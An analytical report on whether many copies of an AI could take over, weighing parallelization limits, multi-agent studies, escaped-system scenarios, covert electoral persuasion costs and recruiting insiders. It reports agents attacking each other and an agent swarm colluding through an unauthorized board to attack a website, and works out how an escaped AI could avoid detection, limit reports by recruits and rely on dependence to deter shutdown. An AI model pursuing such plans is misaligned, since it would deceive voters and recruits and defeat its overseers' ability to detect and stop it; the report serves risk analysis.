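A manager who gained a million capable employees would have to divide up the work, set priorities and prevent duplicated work. Mining and drone surveillance might absorb a huge workforce fairly easily, but research and business planning are harder to divide. A new drug or robot also needs prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and a factory, and more thinkers can't shorten those steps much. Rivals might have similar AI systems within a year or two.

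The copies may not be available to plot, either, because a company or government that could run hundreds of millions of human-level workers would have plenty of other jobs for them, such as weapons research.

Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't depend on such large numbers, though. His fallback case on Cold Takes needs only one escaped system and a few human allies, in a world where humans run very little AI. He thinks such a world is in many ways more dangerous than one full of AI systems, because the escaped system would have little competition for servers. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's comparison of the world's spare computers to dry tinder. The system might not even need an ally to rent servers, since cloud customers rarely have to appear in person.

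After multiplying, the escaped AI would still have to overpower humanity, and Karnofsky expects the copies to do that partly by developing new weapons and other technology. So this case also depends on how much a large population of copies can achieve together.

### What many copies can achieve together

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes a common assumption in forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. These forecasts usually assume that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. But two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper, whereas adding a second robot factory can double the number of robots made. Engineers also have to find improvements, install them and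 test them, often in that order, so no number of new engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

Trammell calls the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work "parallelization technology". At any given time, the scarcer of two inputs, researchers or parallelization technology, limits how fast research can move. If this technology improves as quickly as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves even more slowly, research might speed up without continuing to accelerate. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case is likely.

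He also expects copies to be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same weights and context, and they don't need years of education. That could bring a large one-time gain, but it wouldn't remove the limit.

Economists often describe the effect of crowding with a single number, λ (lambda):

speed of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^λ.

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, about the same as for human teams. At those values, a million agents would make progress only 1,000 to 16,000 times as fast as one (own arithmetic).

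In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) thinks even this may be too generous for hard problems. The clearest evidence he found from larger teams suggests logarithmic gains or worse. With logarithmic gains, going from 1,000 agents to a million helps only as much as going from one to 1,000. He argues that extra agents mostly speed up work and do less to make harder problems solvable.

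Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this view. Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A team of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up when they had more time. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluids. Noam Brown, who works on agent teams at OpenAI, gave teamwork less than 10% of the credit and said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well.

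Some newer results are more favorable to large teams. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let agents share discoveries while they worked on unfamiliar puzzles. A team solved as many puzzles as four times as many agents working separately, and its advantage grew with its size. A team could also reliably solve one task that no single agent could. But agents working alone sometimes did better when computing power was short or progress was hard to measure.

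Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for software flaws by groups of Claude agents. The figures here come from a Chinese account of the study, 冷眸's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026). Forty-five agents that could talk to each other found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. The coordinated group used about four times as many tokens and searched much more code. Where both groups searched the same code, the cost per flaw was about equal.

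Some of the apparent benefit of teamwork may therefore come from doing more work. A Stanford study similarly found that, on reasoning problems, one agent nearly always did at least as well as a team given the same amount of computing, because agents can lose information each time they hand work over, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. In programming tests, Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found that teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and that the two groups' scores differed significantly in only one of four settings.

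These results weaken the comparison between headcount and power, but finishing sooner could still matter a great deal in a takeover. An AI that humans might discover at any time would gain a lot from doing a year's work in a month, even inefficiently.

### Do conversations avoid the problem?

Persuasive conversations mostly don't depend on each other. One copy of an AI can argue with a voter without knowing what another copy said to the voter's neighbor, and nobody has to combine the two discussions. Naam notes that such independent jobs can scale linearly, so a million conversations could change about a million times as many minds as one, if there were enough new listeners.

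The copies have to coordinate once they need people to act together. Suppose an AI recruits 100 people and tells each a different story about who it is and what it wants. There are 4,950 pairs of recruits who might meet and compare stories. With 1,000 recruits, there are nearly 500,000 pairs (own arithmetic).

Programming agents have already run into a version of this problem. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a coding company whose agents sometimes built the same feature in two incompatible ways. An earlier version of the system got stuck on conflicting changes. The new version, in which agents record their decisions in shared documents, passed every test. This is an example of the parallelization technology Trammell has in mind.

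A persuader could keep a similar file of what it had told each recruit. At 100 tokens per person, a file on 1,000 people would be 100,000 tokens long (own arithmetic). Reading it all before every reply would take far more computing than a short chat, so each copy would probably look up only the entries it needed. Anyone who found the file would have a list of the whole network.

Getting recruits to act at the right moment is harder. Some will be late, change their minds or want something different in return. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups sharing things such as a budget or a food order. Groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew. Naming a leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents share a budget. Unlike these agents, the copies in a takeover would share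 a goal, but they would still have to deal with people who didn't share it.

Copies can also work against each other. Infobae's *Anthropic detecta que sus agentes de IA se enfrentan entre sí* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three Claude agents conflicting instructions for the same software project without telling any of them about the others. In some groups, the agents attacked each other with self-copying malware. The newer Mythos 5 model reached a truce in 98% of cases, so conflict between copies may become less of an obstacle.

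AI agents have also acted together outside a planned experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* cites an analysis that found about 1,200 agents had made contact through an unauthorized message board, although they were supposed to work in isolation. After they discovered a way to attack the site, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active joined in. Copies can apparently organize themselves very quickly, while their human allies would need more time and persuasion.

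Coordination could also make persuasion stronger. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI personas that join online communities and create a false impression of agreement. People often adjust their opinions to match their peers', so ten apparently independent voices might move someone more than ten private arguments from one chatbot. The paper presents this as a possible harm but doesn't measure its effect. Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content.

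### Moving many voters slightly

Imagine an election with 100 million voters in which the persuader's candidate is behind by 49% to 51%. Closing the gap takes a million people switching sides. If a conversation has a lasting effect of five percentage points, as the Yale team assumed, and that effect carries over to votes, the persuader needs 20 conversations for each switch:

1 million switches × 20 = 20 million conversations.

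If the conversations were spread over 30 days, about 6,500 would be open at a time, which half of one GB200 rack could handle. The tokens would cost $320,000 on Haiku 4.5 or $2.4 million on Fable 5.2. But if only 1% of voters agreed to talk, as in the text-message campaigns, the persuader would have a million conversations and win 50,000 votes, enough to overturn a lead of 0.1 percentage points (own arithmetic). This campaign would run out of willing listeners long before it ran out of chips or money.

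An assistant that people already use could get around that limit. By the earlier estimate, ChatGPT might hold the equivalent of 6.7 million political conversations a day. If a tenth of them were in this country, it would reach 20 million conversations there in a month. But if gentler arguments had a lasting effect of one point instead of five, it would need 100 million conversations for the same total effect. That would take about five months (own arithmetic), and many of the conversations would be with the same people.

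Current models may be able to plan such a campaign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A version with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Because the operation was simulated, the test can't show how many real people would have changed their votes.

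If an AI's campaign succeeded, the candidate would hold the office and would have no particular reason to obey the AI. A politician who used AI to win would gain power directly, but a misaligned AI would need a candidate who already wanted something useful to it, such as weaker oversight of AI companies, or it would have to persuade the winner as well.

Mass influence may therefore be most useful to people who already have some power. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) compares Mali and Ethiopia and warns that risks can also arise where political actors can easily organize and direct online influence. It adds that gaps in language and training data may limit fully autonomous campaigns. An AI without a party, police force or television station would have fewer ways to turn a small change in opinion into control.

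### Recruiting a few people in key positions

Suppose an AI needs five cloud company employees to hide its use of their employers' servers, and has found 1,000 people with suitable jobs. A copy talks to each of them every day for 30 days, for a total of 30,000 conversations. Only about ten would be open at a time. Including hidden reasoning, some research on each person and a summary of earlier chats, the tokens would cost about $13,000 on Fable 5.2 (own arithmetic).

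What limits this plan is the chance that somebody reports it. Call the chance of recruiting any one person *p* and the chance that the person reports the approach *r*. If the AI approaches people one after another, most may do neither, but:

expected recruits before the first report = *p* ÷ *r*.

If 1% of people join and 5% report the AI, it would gain an average of 0.2 recruits before the first report, and its chance of getting all five would be about one in 7,800. If only 0.1% report it, the average rises to ten recruits and the chance of getting all five rises to 62% (own arithmetic, with illustrative rates).

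The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula, but more copies would let the AI approach all 1,000 people in the same month, before a report can warn the rest. At the first pair of rates, it would then gain about ten recruits, but 50 people would report it. That might work if the AI needed its allies for only a few days, but it seems much riskier if they had to keep a secret for a year.

If someone reported one of the AI's messages, the plan might still continue, since people receive strange messages all the time and a security team could mistake it for an ordinary scam. Using a cheap model to screen for sympathizers would also improve the odds. Screening works better for finding someone to rent a server, which almost anyone can do, than for finding a sympathetic minister or AI company head, because there are so few of them.

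The table compares the two examples (own arithmetic).

| | Closing a two-point gap among 100 million voters | Recruiting five insiders |
|---|---|---|
| People who must talk to the AI | up to 20 million | about 1,000 |
| Conversations | 20 million | 30,000 |
| Open at a time, over 30 days | about 6,500 | about 10 |
| Tokens on Fable 5.2 | $2.4 million | $13,000 |
| Limit that binds first | Too few willing listeners | Somebody reports the approach |

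Neither plan involves anywhere near a million simultaneous conversations. A service with many users could still help with recruitment, because some users will hold important jobs. If officials used an assistant with a billion users at the same rate as everyone else, about one in eight would already be talking to it (own arithmetic). Those officials would have no unusual approach to report, and the assistant might have a good deal of information about their work and worries.

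### When size makes a campaign easier to stop

Copies of one model tend to share weaknesses more than people do. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* calls this risk "monoculture collapse" and argues that adding more agents built on the same model doesn't make a group more reliable if they all have the same blind spots. Trammell similarly suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In a persuasion campaign, thousands of copies might invent the same false story, and a journalist who noticed it in one conversation could search for it in others.

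Schroeder and colleagues explain that investigators usually find fake accounts by looking for activity too similar to be a coincidence. An AI can avoid this by varying its slang, pictures and posting times. It is harder to hide that all the accounts are slowly pushing in the same direction, and they suggest that platforms watch for such shifts. But real grassroots movements do this too, so platforms would sometimes accuse innocent people.

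Every conversation also creates a possible witness. If a covert campaign talked to a million people and only one in 10,000 complained, there would still be about 100 complaints (own arithmetic). A human conspiracy with hundreds of members would also have many potential informers, but AI copies may be less likely to inform on the campaign. In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* said there was no evidence so far that any agent had tried to report or stop the swarm.

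Small changes in opinion are hard to notice from outside. In the election example, support has to rise from 49% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a pollster would need to survey about 39,000 people before the campaign and another 39,000 after it (this report's calculation, allowing a 5% rate of false alarms). Ordinary polls are far smaller, and opinion shifts during elections for many other reasons. The developer's logs would give better evidence.

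Discovery doesn't always defeat a campaign, either. Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome it, because people who learn that much of what they read is fake may stop trusting anything. That could suit a government that wants to confuse its opponents, but it is much less useful to an AI that needs particular people to trust it and let it use their names.

A company can stop a million copies running on its service with a single decision, which no government can do to a human army, and this is the copies' greatest weakness. If the copies had moved to property of their own, Karnofsky thinks humans might hesitate to attack that property once the AI had enough allies and weapons, especially if its intentions were still unclear.

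Before then, the copies' best protection may be that people depend on them. If hospitals, banks and government offices all used the same model, switching it off would cause immediate harm, while the evidence against the model might be ambiguous. An organization that keeps a separately trained model ready as a replacement could act on weaker evidence, because a mistaken shutdown would do it much less harm.
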